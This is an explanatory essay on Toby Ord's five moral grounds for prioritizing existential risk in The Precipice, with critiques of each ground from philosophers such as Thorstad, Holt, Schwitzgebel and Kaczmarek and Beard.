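# Toby Ord's five moral grounds for prioritizing existential risk

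## What is Ord's argument, and why does it give five reasons instead of one?

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk that humanity will lose its future for good. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that protecting humanity from such risks is the defining challenge of our time. The title is his name for the period that began in 1945, when the first atomic bomb put self-destruction within humanity's reach. Ord came to the subject reluctantly, from work on global health and poverty, and helped found effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Most of the book is about particular dangers and how to reduce them. In the second chapter, Ord gives five separate reasons why existential risks matter so much, which he calls moral foundations.

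### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), he describes this potential as the set of all the futures that humanity could still bring about, some of them extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe permanently shrinks that set to a few much worse futures. Extinction leaves a single future, one without people. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but have no civilization and no way to rebuild one. In a permanent dystopia, civilization survives but is locked into what Ord calls, in his book *The Precipice*, "a terrible form, with little or no value".

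Ord counts a catastrophe as existential only if the loss is permanent, which excludes some of the worst events in history. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but European civilization did not collapse, so Ord does not count the plague as an existential catastrophe. A world tyranny that could never fall would count, even if it came to power without killing anyone. Ord is also content for *Homo sapiens* to change, or for other beings, including digital ones, to succeed us, as long as they could fulfil the potential that humanity has now.

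Permanence is also Ord's reason for not leaving future people to look after themselves, even though they will probably be richer and more capable than we are. He argues that they could not repair a loss of this kind, and that in the case of extinction they would not exist to try.

In the book, Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest risk was unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human flourishing, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. These are personal estimates from 2020, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found even that margin surprisingly narrow, and could not tell whether the AI figure covers deliberate misuse as well as systems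 that seize control. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers but said that none of the old ones had "moved that far".

The exact values matter less to the moral argument than their rough size. If Ord is anywhere near right, an existential catastrophe could well happen to people now living, so there is reason for concern even without multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes.

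### The five grounds

The philosopher Theron Pummer, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives page references for each of the five arguments. The arguments take up about fifteen pages in total, and nearly half of those pages are about the future.

- The present: in almost any realistic scenario, an existential catastrophe would be terrible for everyone alive when it struck. It would cut their lives short and destroy what they cared about.
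- The future: it would prevent trillions of people from living good lives, and with them the beauty and the achievements of all later history.
- The past: some ten thousand generations built up the knowledge and prosperity that we inherited. We cannot repay them, but we may owe it to them to pass the inheritance on, and a generation that let everything end would fail in that duty.
- Civilizational virtue: if we think of humanity as a single agent, it is behaving like a reckless adolescent, risking the rest of its life for the sake of the next few hours. It lacks prudence and patience.
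- Cosmic significance: Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life. If so, our destruction would remove the only beings who can understand the universe or deliberately shape it for the better.

### How the list took shape

Ord had given a different list of five reasons in September 2017, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good (Wiblin 2017, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*). Ord began with the well-being of future generations, which he called the strongest argument. His second reason was humanity's future achievements in art and science, for anyone who thinks that happiness is not what matters. The other three were the partnership between generations, virtue, and cosmic significance. The list had no separate reason based on people now alive. Ord did point out that killing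 more people can never make a disaster less bad, but he offered this as a preliminary appeal to intuition. Wiblin was the one who brought up people alive today, saying that they would find much less meaning in their work if they learned that everyone was going to die in 2040.

By late 2019, when Ord was giving talks about the forthcoming book, the list had its final form. He had merged well-being and achievement into a single ground, the future, and had put the present first. He had also narrowed the appeal to virtue. The 2017 version covered both individuals, for whom care for distant generations can be a form of compassion or even of parental love, and humanity as a whole. The later versions concentrate on humanity as a whole. The most important change was putting the present first, because the 2017 list included little that would persuade someone who cared only about people now alive.

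Ord credits several of the ideas to others. The argument from the past goes back to the eighteenth-century political theorist Edmund Burke. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *ethics of existential risk* quotes his 1790 description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. The argument from civilizational virtue draws on the picture of a species whose power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord took that picture from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped to work out in the 1980s that nuclear war could darken and chill the planet. Ord names Sagan again on cosmic significance, along with the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark.

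### Why Ord wanted more than one

Ord was motivated partly by dissatisfaction with the usual argument, which held that even a tiny chance of extinction matters enormously because the future could contain something like 10 to the power of 30 people. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had always found this "a bit like a trick". He compared it to a proof that zero equals one, where you cannot find the faulty step but remain unconvinced. He added that readers from the humanities could find it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions on such a basis.

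Yet in the same interview Ord said that the long-term future is the reason that "moves me the most". The two remarks are compatible because Ord distrusts only the arithmetic. He thinks people can be moved by the future without it, by considering how far humanity has come in 200,000 years and imagining that journey continuing.

Ord has two kinds of positive reason for offering several grounds. The first is that they make the conclusion better supported. If the importance of existential risk followed only from one narrow and disputed ethical theory, refuting that theory would undermine the conclusion too. With support from several traditions, the conclusion could survive the loss of any one of them. The second is that several grounds can appeal to more people. Ord told Wiblin that doubters had mostly been thinking only about the well-being of future generations, and might not have realised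 that other ethical traditions "converge" on the same verdict. For example, a reader unmoved by population figures may still feel a debt to past generations.

In 2019, an interviewer asked Ord how far he had been trying to find an appeal for everyone. He answered that he had not gone through everything people believe, and had kept to the grounds he finds compelling himself. That is a fair answer to a charge that he chose arguments merely for their appeal, but it also makes the list one philosopher's selection. Pummer objects that it leaves out important views, some of which may count against prioritizing existential risk.

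### Three ways for five grounds to support one conclusion

Ord's remarks leave room for at least three accounts of how the grounds work together, and they make different demands.

On the simplest account, each ground is enough by itself. This is closest to what Ord says. He writes that nobody has to accept all five, and that "if any one of these arguments works for you", you have a reason to care. The grounds need not be independent of one another, and a reader can drop a bad one and keep the rest. But each ground must then support Ord's conclusion by itself. If a reader accepts only the duty to past generations, their case for prioritizing existential risk is only as strong as that duty makes it.

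The grounds might instead add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the case for spending money on global health a strength of 10 and each of Ord's five grounds a strength of 3. No single ground outweighs global health, but all five together do, with a total of 15. To reach that total, the reader must accept every ground and be able to measure a debt to ancestors on the same scale as the value of future lives. The grounds must also be distinct, and there is reason to doubt that they are. A duty to pay our inheritance forward is partly a duty to future people, and the prudence that humanity lacks is prudence about its own long-term flourishing. Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes a passage in which Ord allows that one may treat civilizational virtues as fundamental or merely as a useful way of diagnosing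 weaknesses. If they are only a way of diagnosing weaknesses, they add no moral weight of their own. If the past and virtue grounds only repeated what the future ground had already counted, the total would fall from 15 to 9, which is less than the 10 for global health.

The third account is for people who do not know which moral theory is true. They weigh each ground by how likely they think it is to be correct, much as an investor spreads money over several funds. Ord has worked on this problem, as co-author of a book on moral uncertainty, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews he appeals to it in *The Precipice*. Someone may be fairly confident that there is nothing good in itself about creating happy people. But that person could be wrong, and extinction would then have thrown away a wonderful future, whereas survival leaves the decision to later and perhaps wiser generations.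 (Pummer replies that survival can also close off options, if humanity gets stuck in a terrible state.)

Hedging of this sort requires some way to compare what is at stake under different theories, and the obvious way is to multiply the stakes under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. But Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, notes that under certain approaches to moral uncertainty, the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, dominates as soon as one finds it plausible at all. Suppose the total view has a probability of one in ten and the future is worth a million on its scale. It then contributes 100,000, while the other four grounds, at 3 apiece, contribute 12. The case now rests almost entirely on the size of the future, which is the argument Ord set out to supplement.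 One could cap the influence of any single theory, but would then have to justify the cap.

### From a reason to a priority

The three accounts also differ in how strong a conclusion they can support, and Ord states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. He told the Future of Life Institute that a reader who accepts one ground has reasons to care about not letting our future be destroyed. Pummer reads the second chapter as claiming at least that reducing existential risk matters more than the small share of the world's resources devoted to it would suggest. In the book's introduction, Ord calls it the defining challenge of our time.

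The first of these is easy to establish, since almost any moral view gives some reason to prevent the ruin of the world. But as *ethics of existential risk* explains, one can think it good to reduce existential risk without thinking that it should come first, because priority also depends on how much difference extra effort would make and how many people already work on the problem. It may be much harder to lower the risk of extinction than to improve the lives of farmed animals. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the long-term future matter especially, can still put existential risk first because they think the stakes are so much greater. Someone who cares about existential risk on other grounds, and thinks it about as important as other major global problems, may have to rank it lower. Aird, who prioritizes existential risk himself, raises this objection to Ord's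 argument.

Each ground can be much weaker and still support Ord's middle claim, that the world should do more about existential risk than it does. When so little effort goes into a problem, even a moderate reason can justify more. Ord also does not think that giving the problem priority requires everyone to drop everything else. In 2019 he called existential risk the central issue of our time, but said in the same answer that effective altruism would be much worse if it specialised in one area. He was giving the proceeds of the book to organisations that work on the long-term future, and continued to give from his own income to global health.

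## How far do harm to the living and the value of the future carry the case?

### Harm to people now alive

Ord's first ground concerns people alive today, so it needs no theory about future people. If a policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive from 2% to 1.9%, it saves 8 million lives in expectation (the number of deaths multiplied by the change in probability). The forum essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts years instead of lives. With 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, sudden extinction would take about 32.5 years from each person on average, or 247 billion years in total. The same cut of 0.1 percentage points would therefore save 247 million years of life in expectation.

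Whether this makes existential risk a priority depends on how much it costs to reduce. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. Their proposed package of measures against these includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year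 for ten years. Around 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if foreigners and future generations are not counted.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a plausible judgement but do not derive. By their figures, the package's costs would exceed its benefits if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

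The harm to people alive today can therefore justify a lot of spending. But some existential catastrophes would kill nobody. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that humanity could in principle end painlessly, with everyone disappearing at the end of a natural life, and someone who cares only about harm to the living would have no reason to object to that.

Harm to people alive now also gives little reason to prioritize existential catastrophes over other very large disasters. For them, a war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everybody. Shulman and Thornley point out that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, fifty times his figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. A reader who accepts only this ground should worry about the whole 5%, and would rank nuclear war much higher than Ord does. The same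 reader has little reason to pay for refuges, shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization, because they would save hardly anyone now alive. The value of refuges lies almost entirely in what the survivors' descendants might do.

### Would our lives mean less if nobody came after us?

Jim Holt, reviewing *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books in 2021, complained that Ord had overlooked a reason that concerns our own lives. Holt takes it from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asked in lectures in 2012 how we would feel if we learned that a supernova would destroy the world in a hundred years, or that everyone had become infertile. Neither event would shorten the life of anyone now alive. Scheffler thinks we would still find the news profoundly depressing, because we do so much on the assumption that others will carry it on. Looking for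 a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions would lose much of its point, though friendship, games and sensory pleasures would keep their value.

Ord agreed when Wiblin put a similar thought to him in 2017, and added that the danger gives our time a special meaning because we are responsible for getting humanity through it. Ord did not include Scheffler's argument among his five grounds, although it would fill a gap in the first by giving people alive today a stake in preventing even a painless end to humanity.

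It is less clear how large this stake is. If the meaning of our lives depends on our confidence that humanity will go on, then a catastrophe that nobody foresaw would not have made anyone's life less meaningful, and false reassurance would work as well as safety. The argument is stronger if our projects fail when nobody is left to continue them, whether or not we ever find out. Either way, it does not extend very far into the future. Holt recalls the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day end. We laugh because the end is billions of years off. Holt welcomes this limit. He thinks we should do enough to give our present projects a good chance of succeeding, and leave the rest to later generations.

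### What extinction would take from the future

Ord's second ground, the value of the future, has no such limit. Its best-known statement comes from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whom Ord calls his mentor. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought that the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could recover and human history could continue for millions of years.

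In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison, with 80% dead instead of 99%. As Parfit had guessed, only 23% of the British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the second step was larger. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that survivors could have a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as a utopia. In an American sample, the three figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

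Ord's explanation fits these results. He told the Future of Life Institute that people are simply not thinking about the distant future, rather than really believing that it matters less. However, half of the British group and most of the Americans kept their view after the reminder, so inattention cannot fully explain the results.

Economists sometimes hold that a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later, a view called pure time preference. Ord rejects this, though he accepts discounting money because people expect to be richer later, when it will be less useful to them. With pure time preference of 1% a year, he says, an older brother's life would matter more than his younger brother's, even if the two lives were equally long and good. The same rate makes an event 10,000 years from now about 21,000 times as important as the same event 11,000 years from now, and hardly anyone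 sees a difference between the two. Ord does make one important exception, which the forum post *the discount rate is not zero* explains. He discounts the future for the chance that a catastrophe will have prevented it from arriving.

Ord thinks the future could hold great achievements and more justice as well as happiness. He told Wiblin that most of humanity's great works of art, music and science probably lie ahead of us. There is also much less slavery than there once was, and more representative government, and he expects that a long future would give us room to continue this progress. Holt thinks Ord is more comfortable with these goods than with sums of happiness, and they make this ground less dependent on one theory of value. They will not persuade a reader who denies that creating good lives is a reason to do anything, unless that reader thinks beauty or knowledge is worth having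 for its own sake.

The public seems to weigh several of these considerations together. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that Americans' most popular reasons for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a failed duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. But when asked to rank eight social goals, respondents put preventing extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

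### Do the demands of the future have a limit?

Holt agrees with Ord that we should not count people for less because they live later, but he thinks this leaves Ord with a different problem. Suppose every century of civilization is worth the same amount, V, and carries a 1 in 6 risk of extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving the first century is 5/6, its chance of surviving the first two is 25/36, and so on. These chances add up to 5, so the expected value of the future is 5V. (Holt gets 6V because he counts the present century as certain.) Permanently halving the risk would raise the expected value from 5V to 11V, a gain of 6V. Halving the risk again would add 12V, and a third halving would add 24V.

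Each step towards safety therefore makes the next one more valuable. Unless the sacrifice each step requires grows even faster, we have no natural place to stop, and Holt fears that we would become "moral slaves" to the future. He imagines humanity giving up every dangerous technology to live on nuts and berries and write lyric poems. Only natural risks would then remain, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the future would be worth roughly 10,000V, so almost any sacrifice now would seem small in comparison.

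Ord never asks for this. He argues that humanity needs further technology to flourish, and in the book he suggests that the world should spend at least as much on securing its future as on ice cream, with perhaps 1% of world output as a longer-term target. Holt objects that Ord's principles would require more. Ord replies that valuing people equally, whenever they live, does not settle how much anyone must give up for them. Most of us already think that people matter equally wherever they were born, but few of us conclude that we must give away everything we own.

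This is a good reply for a theory that limits sacrifice, but the limit has to come from elsewhere in ethics, because the value of the future doesn't supply one. Shulman and Thornley share Holt's worry when it comes to governments. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them, and voters would soon remove it. They argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass that test and later measures achieve less. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

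### Why the risk has to fall

Holt's sums assume that any reduction in the risk lasts forever. Suppose instead that we halve the risk for this century only, after which it returns to 1 in 6. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by one twelfth, from 10/12 to 11/12. Surviving is worth 6V (this century plus the 5V expected afterwards), so the gain is only 0.5V.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad uses this result to argue against the overwhelming importance of existential risk. In the simple model, which he takes from Ord, removing any fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of V, the value of one century, however high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. A higher risk means more danger to remove, but also that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of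 this century's risk would be worth only one more century. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk does not strengthen the case for working on it and often weakens it. High risk in later centuries acts as a steep discount on the value of everything beyond them, a discount that Ord accepts.

The result changes if the danger passes. With a risk of 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later century, getting through this century is worth about 10,000V, and the same one-century cut in risk adds one twelfth of that, or 833V.

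| Risk of extinction | Expected value of the future | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 in every century | 5V | |
| Halved in every century | 11V | 6V |
| Halved in this century only | 5.5V | 0.5V |
| 1 in 6 in this century, then 1 in 10,000 | 8,333V | |
| Halved in this century, then 1 in 10,000 | 9,167V | 833V |

Ord had recognized this himself in *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a March 2020 podcast by Robert Wiblin, Arden Koehler and Keiran Harris. He concluded that the constant-risk model implies that work on existential risk is very important, "but not that it's overwhelmingly important". The stronger conclusion requires that humanity can fairly soon reach existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low.

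The value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on how soon the dangerous period ends. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards. The reduction is worth 160V if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, about 27V if it lasts ten, 3V if it lasts twenty, and only 0.1V if it lasts fifty. He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

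Ord thinks the dangerous period must be short, since humanity cannot survive many centuries at a risk of 1 in 6 per century. But the period would also be short if it ended in extinction, so anyone who expects security needs a reason to think we will reach it. Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. He estimates that uniting the largest nations with everyone else would give decision-makers at most twenty times their current stake in survival, whereas the risk in the example above has to fall by a factor of more than 1,600. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model behind this hope treats consumption as the source of danger, while Ord's largest risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but for a long time it would do little against an engineered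 pandemic or a hostile AI. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period.

These are good reasons not to take existential security for granted, but the case from the value of the future does not depend on being confident of it. Suppose there is only a 1 in 10 chance that security follows this century, and that otherwise the risk stays at 1 in 6. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 84V. If the chance of security is 1 in 100, it is still worth almost 9V. In the discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one contributor suggests treating the risk as constant but unknown, so that each century we survive is evidence that it is low. If every possible level of risk is equally likely at the start, the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if we survive the first, 1/4 in the third if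 we survive the second, and so on, and the expected number of centuries is infinite.

The value of a century might also grow. Thorstad finds that with a constant 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5V even if value grows with the square of time. A commenter on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks this growth is far too modest, since humanity now uses so little of the sun's energy that later centuries could be worth a billion times as much as ours. If they reached that level after ten more centuries, with a 1 in 6 risk per century, halving this century's risk would be worth about 80 million V. Thorstad doubts growth on this scale, because demographers expect the population to shrink and making people a million times richer would not make them a million times better off.

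Neither side can settle this by calculation. The overwhelming version of Ord's second ground depends on assigning some real probability to a very long or very rich future, and the smaller that probability is, the closer the argument comes to the kind of reasoning he compared to a trick. A weaker version survives Thorstad's challenge, because half the value of a century of civilization is still a great deal. Thorstad accepts that more work on existential risk may well be worthwhile at present levels of spending, but he disputes that it must be astronomically more valuable than reducing poverty.

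### Schwitzgebel's case against longtermism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Against Longtermism*, wants to lower existential risk as much as Ord does, and thinks even a 1 in 100 chance of extinction should be a major focus of world attention. He objects only to justifying this by what may happen in a million years. Like Thorstad, he doubts that our time is uniquely dangerous, since better technology will give more people the means to destroy everyone. When a reader replied that even a small chance of lasting safety could dominate the calculation, he agreed that a 1% chance might be reasonable and that his objection about our time could not succeed on its own.

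His second objection is that we cannot tell which actions would improve the distant future. A nuclear war that almost destroyed humanity might delay more dangerous technologies and teach the survivors caution. A longtermist who thought it 51% likely that such a war would improve our distant prospects might have to favour it. Schwitzgebel thinks the harm to ourselves, our children and our grandchildren is reason enough to avoid one. The objection is weaker against preventing extinction, since extinction would certainly end humanity's prospects, than against more roundabout plans to improve the distant future.

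Schwitzgebel also thinks we may reasonably care most about those closest to us, as Confucian ethics recommends. We would care a great deal about our children, less about their grandchildren, and only slightly about descendants sixty generations on. Because this is concern for particular people and societies, Ord's example of the two brothers does not apply to it. It would weaken the ground based on the future's value without removing it, and leave most of the weight on the next hundred years or so. His last worry is that longtermists may find the distant future so intoxicating that they neglect the people around them. He does not accuse Ord of this, and mentions Ord's work on global health.

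## Do duties to the past, civilizational virtue and cosmic significance add anything?

In *The Precipice*, Ord says he is most confident in the grounds based on the present and the future. His other three grounds matter most to readers who are unmoved by the value of the future, for instance because they don't think creating happy people is good in itself. For these readers, a ground adds something only if it gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on the value of future lives.

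### What do we owe to past generations?

Ord's argument from the past starts with projects that no generation could finish alone, such as ending war and understanding nature. Extinction would end the hopes of those who began them. Ord quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote in about AD 65 that it would take many generations to uncover nature's secrets. Our ancestors also trusted us to look after what they had made. We owe them a debt, which we can meet only by helping those who come next. After the birth of his daughter, Ord apologized to his parents for never being able to repay them, and they told him that parents expect nothing back, only that their children will pass the care on. Ord also appeals to the value of the heritage itself. Some philosophers think we should respond to valuable things mainly by protecting and cherishing them, and extinction would destroy every temple, poem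 and tradition at once.

The hopes of the dead carry little authority by themselves. Our ancestors hoped for a just world, but they also hoped that their own tribe or religion would triumph, and we feel no duty to fulfil that hope. If we honor only their hope for justice, that is because we already think a just world is worth having.

The duty to repay past generations by benefiting future ones has a different weakness. It requires us to treat the next generation well, but a couple who choose to have no children do not wrong their parents. The duty is therefore a strong reason to prevent an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia, in which people would inherit a ruined world. It is a much weaker reason to prevent extinction, apart from the harm to children already alive, because nobody would be left to inherit anything.

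Heritage adds more, since we can mourn the death of a language without supposing that its future speakers would have been happy. But a few million people could preserve the temples and poems, so this reason does not grow with the size of the future. It is also unclear whose heritage this is. *A Partnership for the Ages* (2022) defends Burke's partnership between generations, including an obligation to respect the legacy of the past, but focuses especially on the traditions that tie national societies together. Ord needs a partnership of the whole species, even though its members spent much of history destroying one another's temples.

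### Would extinction waste the sacrifices of the dead?

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), published a few months before Ord's book, the philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard give a more exact argument from duties to the past. They address people who think an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Suppose everyone alive agreed to end humanity. Nobody living would have a complaint, and no future people would exist to make one. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we would still wrong those of our forebears who made sacrifices for posterity, because we would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

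Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Jeff will die without one, through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael as well as harming himself. Kaczmarek and Beard generalize this into the Unfinished Business Account. On this account, if someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs the giver by failing to promote that good.

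They set limits on what the dead can ask of us. Nobody can oblige us to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves, and a duty to the past is decisive only if it broadly fits our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life. Because the account depends on sacrifice, it fits the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped prevent the firing of nuclear weapons during false alarms, but does not obviously fit slaves and conscripts, who did not choose their sacrifices, or the many people who worked only for themselves and their own children. So we may owe this duty to only a small part of the hundred billion people who came before us.

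Elizabeth Finneron-Burns made two main criticisms in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). The first, about the duty itself, is that we cannot betray the trust of the dead, because trust requires a prior agreement and we have made none with them. Suppose a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns thinks they have not betrayed her. She also finds it unclear how much we would have to achieve to realize the full benefits of a sacrifice.

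Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray the woman's trust, but may have a good enough excuse. She trusted them to respond to the reasons that her sacrifice gave them, and this kind of trust requires no agreement. But saving the money would require the neighbours to make a sacrifice too, which is perhaps too much to ask. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that there need be no cut-off for how much we must achieve, because a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. Whether we have a duty depends on how much more worthwhile we could make it, how much we would have to give up, and how willing we would be to bear such a burden anyway.

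This reply saves the duty but makes it rather weak. If a strong wish for a new kitchen can outweigh a million-dollar sacrifice, our own wishes could outweigh much of what we owe to the dead. A duty like that seems unlikely to make existential risk a global priority by itself.

Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument relies on a controversial assumption its audience may reject, that existence can benefit someone. Jeff already existed when he received his new liver, but if humanity survives, the main beneficiaries will be people who would otherwise never have existed. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they make this assumption, but think it is modest. Most of the people they want to persuade deny only that we have a moral reason to create good lives, and can agree that a good life is good for the person who lives it. Kaczmarek and Beard add that many of us would never have been born if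 there had been a nuclear war during the Cold War. We are grateful to those who prevented one, even though never existing would not have been worse for us.

The argument therefore does not rely on a duty to create happy people, which is an advantage over the ground based on the future. It still requires the future to contain something good, whether happy lives or great achievements, because otherwise extinction would not waste anyone's sacrifice.

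### The unfinished story

Someone might care about what our ancestors began without thinking we owe them anything. In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of humanity's long-term endeavours were not yet complete. Knutzen (2023) develops this idea in *Unfinished Business*, but is sceptical that duties to the dead can explain why extinction would be bad.

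Knutzen distinguishes between perpetuation-value, the value of continuing something good, and progress-value, the value of bringing a worthwhile project closer to its goal. We can go on making people happy forever without getting closer to a goal. Science, however, aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which our species has only just begun to approach. Humanity is about 300,000 years old, but relativity and quantum mechanics are only about 100, and we decoded the human genome recently. Knutzen thinks such progress would matter even if it made nobody better off. The prospect of discovering a unified theory of physics, for example, seems meaningful even if we imagine that the theory would add nothing to anyone's well-being.

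Suppose people holding lights stood in a chain that formed a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody would ever see it. The exercise would be pointless if the participants got nothing out of it, and Knutzen raises the obvious worry that the pattern of discoveries over the centuries is no different. Knutzen answers that science aims at something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. Only the first reason is independent of the value of those lives, and a reader who thinks that only well-being matters will reject that reason.

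The argument from humanity's unfinished projects is the best candidate for a reason rooted in history that does not depend on the value of future lives. But it would no longer apply once humanity had finished every worthwhile project, because extinction would then leave nothing incomplete. Knutzen accepts this limit, since there may be other reasons to continue. The argument also overlaps with Ord's second ground, which already includes humanity's future achievements.

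Ord also suggests that if we died out now, humanity would lose its last chance to repair the damage it has done to nature and to make amends for its persecutions and genocides. Knutzen disagrees, arguing that the need to make amends for past injustice, like the need to feed the hungry, is a reason to act if humanity continues but not a reason to keep the species going.

### Is humanity enough of an agent to be imprudent?

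In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) gives the time scale behind his comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent. A typical species lasts around a million years, and humanity is 200,000 years old. If we shrink this span to a human life of 80 years, humanity is 16, and a decade, which politicians consider long-term, lasts about seven hours. Like an adolescent, humanity is growing stronger very quickly, but it has no guardian to keep it out of trouble. Ord thinks it lacks prudence and patience, and also self-discipline, because we recognize that the future matters and still do not act.

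The charge that humanity is reckless should not rely too heavily on comparing its age to a person's, because the result depends on how long humanity will last. Ord has also described humanity as being in its earliest infancy. If it survived for 500 million years, it would now be about twelve days old on this scale, too young to be called reckless. The charge has to rest on what humanity now knows and is able to do.

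A more basic problem is that humanity may not be able to have virtues. Ord grants that it "is not a coherent agent" and that its members constantly compete. He replies that this is true of all collective agents, yet we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company has directors who can decide on its behalf, and humanity has nothing similar.

Sandberg offers a more careful defence. A group may have a virtue because most of its members have it, but some virtues belong to the group as a whole. Scientists are often biased, for example, yet the scientific community can slowly weed out their mistakes through its shared methods. Sandberg draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who thinks that a group has a virtue when its members, acting as members, commit to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. On this view, prosperity does not show that a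 market is virtuous, because a market can make a whole society prosperous without anyone in it aiming at that.

Humanity has sometimes come close to meeting Fricker's standard. Scientists noticed environmental dangers, activists made them public, and governments responded with laws and treaties such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Sandberg also argues that small groups can change humanity's course, as when delegates at Bretton Woods in 1944 set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is his answer to the objection that history follows general laws, so that humanity no more chooses its behaviour than a gas chooses its pressure. He still calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because humanity has little control over what separate states do, but he thinks this capacity may be growing.

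If Sandberg is right, it may be too early to call humanity imprudent. Ord attributes part of the neglect of existential risk to the incentives of separate states. Britain, for example, would pay the full cost of its own efforts but receive only about 1% of the benefit, because it has about 1% of the world's population. Each government could therefore be acting prudently for its own citizens while the world remained in danger. This would be a failure to coordinate, which is not obviously also a defect of character.

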